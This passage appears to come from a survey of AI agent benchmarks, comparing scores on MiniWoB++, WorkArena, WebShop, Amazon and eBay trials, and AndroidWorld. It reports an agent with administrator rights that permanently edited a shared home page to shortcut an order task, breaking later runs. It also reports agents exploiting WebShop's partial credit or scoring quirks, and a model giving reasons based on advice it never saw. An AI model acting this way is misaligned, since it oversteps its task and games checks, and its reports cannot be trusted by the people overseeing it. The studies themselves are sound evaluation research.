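Human scores are also an imperfect baseline. People succeeded on only 18% of attempts at a task with moving items, most likely because of network delays, so an agent that beats a score like that isn't necessarily better than people at using a computer.

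### The same agents on a business product

Drouin and colleagues built WorkArena to test agents on software that people use at work. It runs on ServiceNow, a cloud platform that companies use for IT requests, staff records and orders. Its 33 tasks include filtering a list, filling in a form with up to 26 fields and ordering a laptop from a catalogue. The agents use real ServiceNow instances with prepared content, and the verifier checks forms and orders by querying the database.

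The tasks are conceptually simple and the instructions give every detail, but the interface is difficult. Some fields appear only after the user fills in others, and some are behind tabs. Even after basic cleaning, the HTML of one page is between 40,000 and 500,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads).

Two years later, *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) tested newer models on both benchmarks. The two studies used different agent software, so only comparisons within a study are safe.

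| Study | Model | MiniWoB | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drouin and colleagues | GPT-4o | 66.1% | 42.7% |
| | Llama 3 70B | 62.6% | 17.9% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 38.9% | 6.1% |
| Lù and Reddy | Gemini 3 Pro | 74.7% | 79.7% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.1% | 58.5% |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | 70.9% | 57.0% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 63.2% | 33.3% |
| | Qwen3.5-2B | 11.8% | 4.2% |

In both studies, these models rank in the same order on MiniWoB as on WorkArena, but the gaps between them are much smaller on MiniWoB. Llama 3 was 3.5 points behind GPT-4o on MiniWoB and 24.8 points behind on WorkArena's ServiceNow tasks. In 2026, the top two models were almost level on MiniWoB but 21 points apart on WorkArena.

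Part of the 2024 gap comes from the set-up. Llama 3 could read only 8,000 tokens at a time and GPT-4o up to 40,000, so the researchers had to cut more from the long ServiceNow pages for Llama 3. Llama 3's shorter limit is still a limitation of the model, and short toy pages don't reveal it.

Gemini 3 Pro even scored higher on ServiceNow than on the toy pages. Some MiniWoB tasks demand a click at an exact position or a quick reaction, which can be harder for a language model than filling in a long form, so the result doesn't show that ServiceNow is easier to use. Among high scorers, MiniWoB may partly measure skills that office software seldom requires.

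*How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger set of models, with scores for ten of them before the study's own training. On one set of tasks from each benchmark, 41 of the 45 pairs of models rank in the same order on MiniWoB++ and WorkArena, and Spearman's correlation is 0.95. On a second, smaller selection of tasks, the correlation falls to about 0.8. In that selection, GPT-4o mini scores slightly higher than the full GPT-4o on the toy pages (66.1% to 64.3%) but much lower on WorkArena (28.6% to 55.7%). Scores on toy pages can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but are a risky basis for choosing between models of similar strength.

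MiniWoB scores are also a risky basis for choosing an agent's design. Giving GPT-4o screen coordinates, and actions that use them, raised its MiniWoB score from 68.2% to 72.6%, but its WorkArena score fell from 45.5% to 41.2%. The fall could be chance, since it is only about one and a half standard errors. Still, a researcher who tuned the agent on MiniWoB alone would have added a feature that showed no benefit on the real product used in WorkArena.

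On WorkArena, all the 2024 models failed every attempt to filter a list, a task most people would find easy. The overall scores don't show this failure. The filter is a non-standard widget behind a hidden menu, so an agent that has mastered ordinary menus and text boxes may still not know how to open it.

### What real pages required

Gur, Furuta and colleagues (2023) had described the problem of long pages a year before WorkArena, in *A Real-World WebAgent with Planning, Long Context Understanding, and Program Synthesis*. They found that simulated pages averaged about 500 tokens, while real pages averaged 7,000 to 14,000 even after they removed scripts and other irrelevant parts. An average real page was too long for most language models of the time. A fixed list of actions was also a problem, because nobody can list in advance every action an unfamiliar site might require.

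WebAgent divided the work between two models. The smaller one, HTML-T5, was trained on HTML from the public web. It broke the instruction into steps, such as entering a city in the search box, and picked out the parts of the page relevant to the next step. The larger one, Flan-U-PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, then wrote a short Python program to carry out that step in the browser.

HTML-T5 also needed examples from the real sites. Gur and colleagues filled in instruction templates, wrote scripts to split each instruction into steps and had Flan-U-PaLM write the programs. They discarded attempts with clear errors and trained HTML-T5 on the rest. The table shows success rates on three live sites.

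| Site | Flan-U-PaLM alone | With HTML-T5 planning | With HTML-T5 page extracts | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 10% | 50% | 0% | 65% |
| Social media | 20% | 20% | 25% | 70% |
| Map | 10% | 30% | 15% | 80% |

A very large model on its own mostly failed, and making only one of the two additions was not enough. HTML-T5 also beat an earlier language-model agent on MiniWoB by 18.7 points, but it was trained separately for those tasks. The same design could therefore work on both toy pages and live sites, but this doesn't show that an agent trained on toy pages would succeed on live sites.

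### Training on one interface and testing on another

Training on some toy pages helps an agent with others, up to a point. Humphreys and colleagues found that an agent learned much faster when it trained on all 104 tasks together than when a separate agent trained on each. Shaw and colleagues left nine tasks out of training, chosen because the skills seemed likely to carry over. The agent scored 28.3 on them, compared with 65.5 when it had trained on them. Training on MiniWoB++ also raised the agent's score on WebShop, a simulated shop, but only by 4 points.

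Lù and Reddy tested transfer in the opposite direction. They had Gemini 3 Pro carry out tasks on WebArena's self-hosted sites, kept 2,322 successful attempts and trained smaller models to copy them. None of the smaller models trained on MiniWoB or ServiceNow.

| Model | MiniWoB before | MiniWoB after | WorkArena before | WorkArena after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.2% | 69.0% | 33.3% | 51.5% |
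| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.1% | 66.9% | 33.6% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.8% | 38.6% | 4.2% | 6.7% |

This is strong evidence that practice on one set of realistic applications can help with an unfamiliar business product. It also shows that a gain on toy pages can be a poor predictor of a gain on real software. The smallest model improved most on MiniWoB, by 26.8 points, but least on WorkArena, by 2.5. The 9-billion-parameter model improved by 5.8 points on MiniWoB and 18.2 on WorkArena.

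Vattikonda and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately on MiniWoB++ and WorkArena, first by having it copy a larger model and then by reinforcement learning. On new variations of the toy tasks it had practised, its success rate rose from 29.5% to 67.2%, about level with GPT-4o. On WorkArena it rose from 8.3% to 35.4%, still below GPT-4o's 42.1%. Without the copying stage, reinforcement learning still brought the model to 43.5% on the toy tasks but left it at 8.0% on WorkArena. Reinforcement learning that works on easy pages can therefore fail to improve a model on a real product. The study didn't test whether training on the toy pages improved results on WorkArena.

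### The case for toy pages

Researchers now use MiniWoB++ mainly for quick trials of methods and as one test among several. *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025) uses it for reinforcement learning from pixels, with the typing tasks removed to keep the action space small. *LifeMem* (2026) uses it as the easy stage before Mind2Web, a collection of human demonstrations on real websites, to study whether experience carries over from simple pages to complex ones.

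Clean resets and rewards are a strong argument for toy pages. During long training on WorkArena, an agent with administrator rights edited its home page to add a direct link to the hardware order form. The verifier accepted the order, but the edit stayed in place after the episode, and later agents failed because their starting page had changed. A toy page has no lasting home page to edit, so researchers can be more confident that the agent caused a failure.

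The simplicity of MiniWoB++ tasks removes much of what makes software hard to use. A task usually takes place on a single page, so the agent doesn't have to find an address on one site and remember it for use on another. The instruction also specifies exactly what earns the reward. Humphreys and colleagues point out that this sets aside the problem of working out what a person wants, which an assistant on a real computer would have to solve.

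Practising an action in isolation may be most valuable when ordinary tasks rarely require it. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, labelled the skills required by 15,700 tasks from four web benchmarks and found that only 0.3% of the labels involved dragging. They also built MiniWeb, a set of 65 linked synthetic websites with working databases, and tested ten models on it. Every model did worst on dragging and similar gestures, with an average success rate of 12.4%. Even MiniWoB's oldest tasks include several kinds of dragging, which more realistic benchmarks rarely test.

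Pham-Dinh and colleagues also tested whether practising such skills separately is enough. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 3,100 short demonstrations, most of them of a single skill, such as setting a slider. On websites it had never seen, its success rate on single skills rose by 24.9 points, but this didn't carry over directly to whole tasks, because the model had learned to follow short instructions for one action at a time. They therefore added a planner, a copy of the same model without this training, which splits a task into steps and hands each one to the trained model. With the planner, success rose by 16.1 points on Online-Mind2Web and 20 points on WebVoyager, which also uses live websites. Those gains come from the planner and the practice together, and the model practised on full websites, which are much closer to real ones than MiniWoB's single pages.

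## WebShop: a mock shop whose agents were tried on Amazon and eBay

A MiniWoB++ task usually fits on one small page, but buying something online takes a search, a look at several products and a choice of size or colour. In *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a mock shop where agents could practise these steps. They then ran the trained agents on Amazon and eBay without further training, a test that Shi and colleagues hadn't run with their airline agents. The agents completed about as many tasks on Amazon as in the mock shop, but a program translated between them and the live site, so they never operated Amazon's pages directly.

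### Building the shop

The researchers scraped 1,181,436 products from Amazon, covering fashion, make-up, electronics, furniture and food. Their shop has four types of page. The search page has a search box, and the results page lists ten products at a time. The item page shows one product with its price and options, and item-detail pages hold longer text such as the description.

The search engine uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by how well their words match the query and gives rare words more weight. A query always returns the same 50 products in the same order, which makes experiments repeatable. But BM25 doesn't recognize when different words mean the same thing. One instruction asked for blackout shades "66 inches in width and 66 inches in height", while sellers often abbreviate these words to symbols and single letters. A human shopper searched again for "66 x 66 blackout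 shades" and found a match.

Crowdworkers wrote the shop's 12,087 instructions, which average 16 words. Each worker saw a product's title, category, options and attributes, and wrote a request that should lead an assistant to the product, without copying the title. The attributes are short phrases such as "waterproof" or "easy to use". The researchers used a program to extract distinctive phrases from each product category, then reviewed the top 200 in each by hand and kept 670 in total. The verifier checks a product's attributes against a list that agents can't see, so an agent has to work out from the product's text whether a shoe, for example, is waterproof.

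### Search and choose

An agent in WebShop has two actions. "Search" takes a query, and "choose" takes the name of a button, which can be a product, an option, a link to another page or "Buy". The agent can search only from the search page. On every other page it chooses from the buttons shown, and choosing "Buy" ends the episode. In a short attempt at the blackout shades task, the agent might search, choose a product, select the size 66"w x 66"h and choose "Buy".

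World of Bits required raw mouse and keyboard input, so its agents could miss a button or fail to open a menu. A WebShop agent instead names the button it wants, and the environment clicks it. Yao and colleagues wanted the hard part to be understanding language and making decisions. They also expected these actions to transfer more easily to real sites, since a fairly simple program can convert a new page into the format the agent knows.

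People use the shop's HTML mode, which looks like an ordinary shop in a browser, while models use its simple mode, which reduces each page to its text and a list of buttons. The human and machine scores therefore come from the same tasks but different interfaces. The main agents also receive the product images in processed form. Removing the images lowered the success rate only from 29.0% to 28.4%, as expected, since the verifier ignores images. The researchers told human shoppers that socks which look blue in the photograph don't count as blue unless the text or an option describes them that way.

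### Scoring a purchase

The reward for a purchase is a fraction between 0 and 1:

reward = type × (attributes matched + options matched + price met) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

"Price met" is 1 if the product is within the price limit and 0 otherwise, and the 1 at the end of the formula stands for that limit. One instruction in *WebShop* asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The verifier turns this into four requirements: two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and the price limit. The table shows three possible purchases, all sneakers.

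| Purchase | Attributes | Option | Price | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterproof, hard sole, wrong colour, $80 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | Met | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Waterproof, soft sole, no colour selected, $80 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | Met | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Waterproof, soft sole, black and blue, $80 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | Met | 4/4 = 1 |

The type factor keeps an agent from earning much for the wrong kind of product. Butter and plant-based meat could both be "cruelty-free", "non-GMO" and sold in packs of two. The factor is 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1, depending on the product categories and on how many nouns the title shares with that of the target product. At 0.1, the first purchase in the table would earn only 0.05. (The formula in the paper's appendix gives 0.5 to products that match the target well and 1 to some that match it less well, presumably by mistake.)

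An agent's score is its average reward multiplied by 100. Its success rate counts only purchases with a reward of 1. Any product that meets every requirement earns full reward, even if it isn't the one the crowdworker saw. When the researchers used the whole instruction as a query, the original product was missing from the 50 results more than half the time. But a program that could see the hidden attributes and tried every combination of options for every result found a purchase worth full reward in 85.4% of tasks.

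Yao and colleagues also checked the automatic reward against human judgement. They rescored 100 purchases by average crowdworkers and 100 by experts, accepting synonyms such as "easy carry" for "lightweight". The average workers' score rose from 74.9 to 76.3, and the experts' from 81.5 to 89.9. No purchase lost points. The automatic reward therefore gives lower scores than a person would, particularly for experts' purchases, which complicates any comparison with live sites, where people did the scoring.

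### The agents and their habits

The simplest agent follows a fixed rule. It pastes the whole instruction into the search box and buys the first result without choosing any options.

The imitation agent combines two pretrained language models, fine-tuned on data from 1,012 human shopping sessions. BART, which generates text, learned from 1,421 human searches how to write queries. BERT, which reads text, learned from 9,558 human choices which button to choose. For a third agent, the researchers trained BERT further with reinforcement learning. They left BART unchanged, because this kind of training can degrade the language a model produces, and had the agent pick from ten queries that BART generated.

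The table gives results on 500 test instructions.

| Shopper | Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 45.6 | 9.6% |
| Imitation | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| All human participants | 75.5 | 50.0% |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

The agent trained by imitation succeeded three times as often as the rule-based one. Reinforcement learning then raised its score by 2.5 points but did not improve its success rate. The agent searched less and looked at fewer products, and the average number of pages it visited per episode fell from 9.4 to fewer than five. It did better on attributes, price and product type, but its score for options fell from 45.2 to 38.9, compared with 73.9 for experts. When asked for the blackout shades, it ran one search, opened a product and bought it, receiving a reward of 0.2, while the human shopper took eight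 actions and received a reward of 1.

The researchers attribute this to a poor balance between exploring and repeating what already works. The partial credit probably encouraged it, since an agent that always gets 0.75, like the buyer who selects no colour, scores well without ever succeeding.

Reinforcement learning also depended on the demonstrations. An agent trained by trial and error alone did worse than the fixed rule.

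### The trial on live shops

Yao and colleagues ran the same three agents on Amazon and eBay using 100 of the test instructions, and also asked crowdworkers to find the products there. Live sites have no hidden attributes to look up, so the researchers scored every purchase by hand with the same formula.

| Shopper | Mock shop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 9.6% | 19% | 7% |
| Imitation | 29.1% | 27% | 21% |
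| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 25% | 21% |
| People | 59.6% (experts) | 65% | 40% |

Success rates measured on only 100 tasks are imprecise. The standard error of a success rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for 27% on 100 tasks is 4.4 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side, or about 18% to 36%. The squared standard error of the difference between two independent rates is the sum of their squared standard errors. The next table applies this to the main comparisons, treating the two sets of results in each as independent.

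| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation over rule, Amazon | 8 points | −4 to 20 |
| Imitation over rule, eBay | 14 points | 5 to 23 |
| People over imitation, Amazon | 38 points | 25 to 51 |
| People over imitation, eBay | 19 points | 7 to 31 |
| Imitation, Amazon over eBay | 6 points | −6 to 18 |
| People, Amazon over eBay | 25 points | 12 to 38 |

The data clearly support the gap between people and agents on both sites, and the imitation agent's lead over the rule on eBay. They don't establish that the imitation agent completed more purchases than the rule on Amazon, where it led by 8 points. All the agents attempted the same instructions, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise. Even then, the 8-point lead would be distinguishable from chance only if the imitation agent had succeeded on nearly all of the 19 tasks that the rule completed.

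The scores with partial credit are more informative. On Amazon, the agent trained with reinforcement learning scored 65.9 and the rule scored 45.8. Because rewards must fall between 0 and 1, the standard error of this 20-point gap is at most about 7. The trained agents therefore picked better products than the rule on Amazon, though they may not have gotten every detail right more often.

The trained agents' success rates differed by two points on Amazon and were equal on eBay. That is too little to separate them, so there is no sign that reinforcement learning in the mock shop led to more successful purchases on live sites. Its effect on how the agent shopped does seem to have carried over. The score for attributes rose from 60.7 to 71.6 on Amazon and from 60.2 to 69.1 on eBay. The score for options fell from 53.7 to 47.0 on Amazon and from 52.3 to 39.5 on eBay, much as it had in the mock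 shop.

The experiment doesn't directly measure whether training transfers, because nobody tested an untrained copy of the agent on Amazon. The rule is a different program, so beating it doesn't show that training improved the agent. Still, the agent that wasn't trained on the demonstrations did worse than the rule even in the mock shop, so it is hard to see what else could explain a 27% success rate on Amazon besides the mock shop demonstrations.

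The results are encouraging but limited evidence that scores in the mock shop agree with scores on real sites. The shoppers rank in the same order in the mock shop and on Amazon, and eBay differs only by a tie. But there are just three agents, and two of them are nearly the same. The trained agents' success rates on Amazon are within 4 points of those in the mock shop, while the rule's roughly doubled. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to Amazon's better search engine, which seems reasonable because the rule always buys the first result.

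Hand scoring may have helped the rule too. The rule never chooses an option, yet it received an option score of 38.0 on Amazon. Either many of the instructions named no option, or the scorers gave credit when a product already came in the right colour or size. If they gave that credit, the mock shop and the live sites had different scoring standards, so similar success rates are weaker evidence that they were equally difficult.

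### What the translator took out of the test

The agents knew only WebShop's text format, so the researchers wrote a program to translate. At each step, it did the following:

1. It fetched the HTML of the current Amazon page through a scraping service and extracted the title, price, options and similar details.
2. It rebuilt these as a WebShop page and reduced that to the simple text mode.
3. It listed the actions that such a page allows, and the agent picked one.
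4. If the agent searched or opened a product, the program worked out the matching Amazon address and fetched that page.

Searching and opening products were the only actions that reached the live site. When the agent chose a colour or "Buy", the program recorded the choice for scoring and sent nothing to Amazon. This prevented real purchases, most of which would have been wrong.

The agents therefore never had to deal with Amazon's layout, close a pop-up, log in or pay. They couldn't click in the wrong place, and they never selected a size and then found it was out of stock. They also didn't have to read long pages, which Gur and colleagues later found to be a major obstacle on real websites. The crowdworkers shopped on the ordinary sites and took 815 seconds per task on Amazon, compared with under 8 for the trained agents, but part of that gap comes from work the agents didn't have to do.

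On Amazon and eBay, the agents faced a different range of products and an unfamiliar search engine. The test shows that their way of writing queries and choosing products still worked. This matters because an agent could easily have learned tricks that work only with one fixed BM25 index. Amazon was a fairly easy test, because the mock shop's products came from there and the agents had trained on the same kind of listing, while eBay's listings were less familiar.

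Yao and colleagues describe the code needed for transfer as minor, and it probably was for two large shops with similar pages. But every further site would need its own translation code, which would need repairs after each redesign.

### Why eBay was harder

Yao and colleagues give two reasons for the lower results on eBay. Its product range differs more from the mock shop's than Amazon's does, and it doesn't allow some categories, such as food. Its search engine also seemed weaker and sometimes returned nothing for long queries.

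Both reasons fit the figures. The rule searches with the entire instruction, so a search engine that fails on long queries should hurt it most. Its success rate was 12 points lower on eBay than on Amazon, and its price score was 67.0 instead of 90.0, which fits if it often found nothing to buy. People can shorten a query when it fails, yet they still did 25 points worse on eBay. This suggests that some of the instructions, all written from Amazon listings, had no perfect match there. If so, part of the drop comes from the tasks rather than from how well the agents adapt to a new site.

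### GPT-4 on the same test

A year later, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *LASER*, repeated the Amazon test with OpenAI's GPT-4, again using 100 instructions and the translation into WebShop's format. They didn't train the model on WebShop, but gave it separate instructions for each type of page, with a list of the actions allowed there. The agent could go back after a poor choice, and it kept a list of the products it had rejected so that it could still buy one if it ran out of steps.

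It succeeded on 50% of tasks in the mock shop and 62% on Amazon, close to the 65% that people had reached. Ma and colleagues think Amazon's stronger search engine explains the better result. In 12 of the 30 mock shop failures they studied, a suitable query had returned no suitable product, which supports this explanation.

The same 30 failures suggest another explanation. In nine of them, the researchers judged that the agent had bought an acceptable product and the reward had wrongly marked it down. One was a green table lamp within the budget that earned only 0.666. If 30% of all failures in the mock shop were of this kind, the true success rate there would be about 65% instead of 50%. That alone could account for the higher figure on Amazon, where people did the scoring. Thirty cases are too few for a precise correction, but a strict verifier can make a simulation look harder than the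 live site. *ShopGym* (2026) tested GPT-5 on matched tasks in real shops and copies of them, and the model succeeded on 72.7% of tasks in the real shops and 72.4% in the copies.

### WebShop in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use WebShop mainly to compare training methods, often alongside ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. A purchase takes only a few steps and a formula scores it, so running thousands of practice attempts is practical. Some projects that generate practice websites also use WebShop as a test.

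Much of this work tries to improve on GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. Basic GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit, so it also reinforces pointless steps in an attempt that ends in a correct purchase. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) also compares the different actions that agents took from the same page. Training with this method raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 7.8% to 72.8%.

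*Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) refined the idea. When comparing attempts that reached the same page, the method gives more weight to those with a similar history, because two agents may have arrived by different routes. It also gives an action credit if it leads to a more promising position within the next two steps. The paper includes results for current models that were not trained on WebShop.

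| Model | Training on WebShop | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | None | 49.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | None | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | None | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | New method | 79.4% |

After 19,200 practice attempts, a small and rather old model outscored much newer ones by 30 points or more. Some of this lead must come from real skill at searching and comparing, but some may come from learning how WebShop awards points. For example, the model may have learned to prefer options that repeat the instruction word for word, which would help little on Amazon. Han and colleagues tested their agents on WebShop and ALFWorld but not on a live shop, so their results can't separate the two effects.

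These training methods also rely on finding moments when different attempts received exactly the same observation, and Han and colleagues require the text to be identical. In a simulated shop whose contents are fixed, the same query always produces the same page. On a live site, a changed price or a new advertisement would prevent a match.

Reinforcement learning helps the newer agents get more purchases exactly right, which it did not do for the 2022 agent. The newer agents use far stronger models, but the reward has also changed. Han and colleagues give 10 points for complete success and nothing for anything less, so a near miss no longer earns partial credit. Shorter episodes also no longer have to mean worse results. In *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025), training cut the number of actions per episode from over seven to about four, while the success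 rate rose from 37% to over 85%.

That study also started from Qwen2.5-7B, for which the other two reported 7.8% and 3.0% before training. It allowed 50 steps per task, while Han and colleagues allowed 15. Prompts, other settings and the size of the shop also affect scores. *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* (2023) used a built-in option that loads only 1,000 random products, so a single search can return a twentieth of them. A score of 79% therefore doesn't prove that an agent shops better than the experts of 2022, who reached 59.6% with the full catalogue.

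WebShop is also becoming less useful for distinguishing the best methods. *TAPO* (2026) reports 77.9% with a model of the same size, and *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two methods at 78.3% and 78.5%. With 500 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for such a score is about ±3.6 points, so these methods are practically tied with the one at 79.4%.

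Other researchers use the shop to study side effects of training. In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model written shopping advice, collected its successful attempts and trained it on them with the advice removed. The model then cited the missing advice in 46% of its test attempts. When the researchers excluded sentences that mentioned the advice from the training signal, the share fell to 3.4% with no loss of success. The success rate doesn't reveal this fault, which matters to anyone who relies on an agent's stated reasons to check its purchases.

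*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, tested how training in WebShop affects an agent's other abilities. It used reinforcement learning to train a model in one of four environments at a time, then tested it in the other three. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, a simulated science laboratory and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In early experiments, performance in unfamiliar environments fell as scores in the training environment rose. Training in WebShop preserved abilities elsewhere moderately well, but less well than training in the laboratory or Sokoban. The amount of information the agent had to sift through and the need to plan ahead mattered more than a realistic subject in making training useful elsewhere, and WebShop scored high on information but low on planning.

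Liu, Guan and colleagues also found that adding small amounts of irrelevant text to the observations during training made agents more robust in other environments. WebShop's simple mode instead removes clutter before the agent sees the page. The finding suggests that a mock shop with some clutter left in might prepare agents better for real ones, though none of the four environments is a live website.

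## AndroidEnv and AndroidWorld: real apps on an emulated phone

WebShop's agents could shop on Amazon only because a program translated every page and action for them. In 2021, Toyama and colleagues at DeepMind built AndroidEnv, a platform that should make such a translator unnecessary. It runs the real Android operating system on an emulated phone, and the agent looks at the screen and touches it. Its first agents mostly played simple games with a much reduced set of touches. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) used AndroidEnv as the base for a benchmark of ordinary chores, such as adding calendar events and sending text messages. The best agents now complete all of them. Tests with popular apps on physical phones have given much lower scores, but those tests used older agents.

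### Taps and swipes

Each AndroidEnv action combines a type (touch, lift or repeat) with a position, given as two numbers between 0 and 1 for the distance across and down the screen. Touch puts a simulated finger on the screen, lift removes it, and repeat does the previous action again. Apps respond to gestures, which the agent has to build from several actions.

| Step | Tap on a button | Swipe up a list |
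|---|---|---|
| 1 | Touch at (0.5, 0.8) | Touch at (0.5, 0.8) |
| 2 | Lift | Touch at (0.5, 0.6) |
| 3 | | Touch at (0.5, 0.4) |
| 4 | | Lift |

A tap and a scroll begin with the same touch. If a lift comes next, Android registers a tap and the button responds. If the finger touches a new position without a lift in between, Android treats it as a moving finger and the list scrolls. A touch followed by several repeats and a lift is a long press. The position that comes with a lift has no effect because the finger isn't touching the screen.

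Every task in AndroidEnv also requires the agent to learn touch gestures. To play chess, for example, it has to learn how to drag a piece across the board as well as how to win. But the same three action types work in every app, and would also work on a physical phone.

### A phone that doesn't wait

Android keeps running while the agent chooses its next action, so the same actions can have different results depending on how long the agent takes. Suppose an agent tries to open an email by touching it in the list and then lifting its finger. If it takes a tenth of a second to choose to lift, the email opens. If the computer is busy and the choice takes most of a second, Android registers a long press, and the app might select the email instead of opening it.

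AndroidEnv can make timing more regular by waiting before it fetches each observation. If the limit is five steps per second, it waits a fifth of a second. The same sequence of actions then takes roughly the same time on each attempt, unless the agent needs longer than the wait to decide. Toyama and colleagues regard having to keep up with the phone as a useful challenge, since a real phone doesn't wait for its user either. Because the emulator can't run faster than real time, collecting experience quickly requires running many emulated phones at once.

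### Task files, rewards and extras

Android has no built-in score or end point, so a researcher writes a file that defines each task. For a task such as setting an alarm, the file would cover four things:

1. **Setup:** which apps to install on the phone.
2. **Reset:** what to do before each episode, such as opening the Clock app, clearing stored data or locking the screen to one app.
3. **Reward:** which signal earns a reward, such as a message that an alarm now exists.
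4. **End:** when to stop, for example when that message arrives or the time runs out.

The reward signal often comes from the app's log, a record of events that the app writes for its developers. OpenAI's Universe mostly used a neural network to read the score off the screen instead. A log message is more dependable, but if the app doesn't already write one, somebody has to add it to the source code.

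Some tasks also offer "task extras", information that an agent would struggle to get from pixels. An extra might be a signal that a menu has opened, the text on the screen or the state of a game in numbers. The agent receives extras only if the researcher requests them. They can speed up learning, but an agent that depends on them will lack that information in any app that doesn't supply it.

### Six tasks, most of them games

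AndroidEnv came with over 100 tasks in about 30 apps, including setting a timer in the Clock app. Toyama and colleagues chose six of these tasks for their experiments. Five were games, and in the sixth the agent had to press a button.

Wrappers, small programs between the agent and the environment, shrank the screen to 80 by 120 pixels. For three of the six learning algorithms, another wrapper divided the screen into a 6 by 9 grid. The agent could touch or lift in any of the 54 cells, which gives 108 actions. An agent choosing among these at random has about a 1 in 216 chance of tapping a given cell in two steps, and about a 1 in 2.5 million chance of making a particular swipe through three cells and then lifting.

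The other three algorithms could choose any position, but they performed well only in games that didn't need complex gestures. The algorithms with the grid did better overall. All the algorithms trained on experience from 128 parallel processes. Nearly every agent learned to play catch, which needs only simple touches and gives frequent rewards. None did anything useful in blockinger, a game of falling blocks with complicated controls, time pressure and rare rewards.

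The wrappers brought back something close to WebShop's dedicated action space. The grid was enough for these six tasks but would be too coarse for many other apps. The top row of a phone keyboard has ten letters, so an agent with six columns couldn't reliably choose between neighbouring ones. Text would be just as hard to read, because if the original screen is 2,400 pixels high, letters 40 pixels tall shrink to 2 pixels.

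Toyama and colleagues wrote that agents trained on AndroidEnv could potentially run on real devices, but they didn't report trying this with any of their agents. A game-playing agent with 108 actions would have had little practical use on a real phone.

### AndroidWorld checks the phone

Log messages suit games, where an app can announce every point. Rawles and colleagues wanted to test ordinary apps without changing their code, so they check the result on the phone itself. They use the Android Debug Bridge (adb), a standard tool through which a computer can send commands to a phone and read its files, databases and settings. AndroidWorld has 116 task templates in 20 apps. These are some of them:

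| Task | What the verifier looks for |
|---|---|
| Create a calendar event with a given date, title and length | A matching event |
| Send a text message to a given number | The message in the phone's message database |
| Set a timer without starting it | The right time on the screen |
| Write a note and text its contents to a given number | The file (half the reward) and the message (the other half) |

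As in WebArena, the agent can reach the result by any route. The verifier doesn't depend on how an app's screens look, so a new layout won't break most checks. The same code for finding a file also works for both a drawing app and a note-taking app.

Rawles and colleagues keep the test conditions as constant as they can. The emulated phone is always a Pixel 6 with Android 13, every app stays at one version, and each episode starts at 15:34 on 15 October 2023. A number called the random seed determines how the template's blanks are filled, so the same seed always produces the same names, dates and messages. All the apps keep their data on the phone and need no login. This makes clean resets possible but excludes most apps people use to shop, travel or follow their friends.

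The agent receives a full-resolution screenshot and a list of the elements on the screen. It can tap, swipe, type, go back or go to the home screen, and it has a few shortcuts, such as a command that sends a text message. Because a tap is now a single action, a language model can take ten seconds to choose its next action without turning a tap into a long press. Slow decisions are still a problem when something on the screen is moving. When Rawles and colleagues adapted the MiniWoB++ tasks to the phone, they kept 92 and left out those that needed near-instant reactions or didn't work on Android.

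### The first results

Rawles and colleagues built an agent called M3A. At each step, a language model chooses an action, then compares the screens before and after the action. It writes a short summary that it can use in later steps. With OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, the best version completed 30.6% of the tasks, compared with 80.0% for people. A web agent adapted for the phone completed 15.5%.

M3A's instructions and summaries helped on AndroidWorld, where a simpler version with the same model and text input scored only 19.8%. On the toy web pages, the simpler version did better, with 67.7% against 59.7%, so testing on them would again have misled a designer.

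M3A's score also varied with the random seed, which sets the details of each task. With three different seeds, M3A completed 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% of tasks. On some tasks it failed every time with one seed but succeeded fairly often with others, because the details can change what the agent has to do. For example, an item might be visible at once in one episode but require scrolling in the next. Switching the emulator to a Pixel 5 with Android 12 made little difference, with a score of 28.4%.

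### From 30.6% to 100%

Scores then rose quickly. This table includes some of the results that *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) collected from other systems.

| System | Year | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| M3A | 2024 | 30.6% |
| UI-TARS-2 | 2025 | 73.3% |
| Surfer 2 | 2025 | 87.1% |
| AGI-0 | 2025 | 97.4% |
| Five systems on the public leaderboard | November 2026 | 100% |

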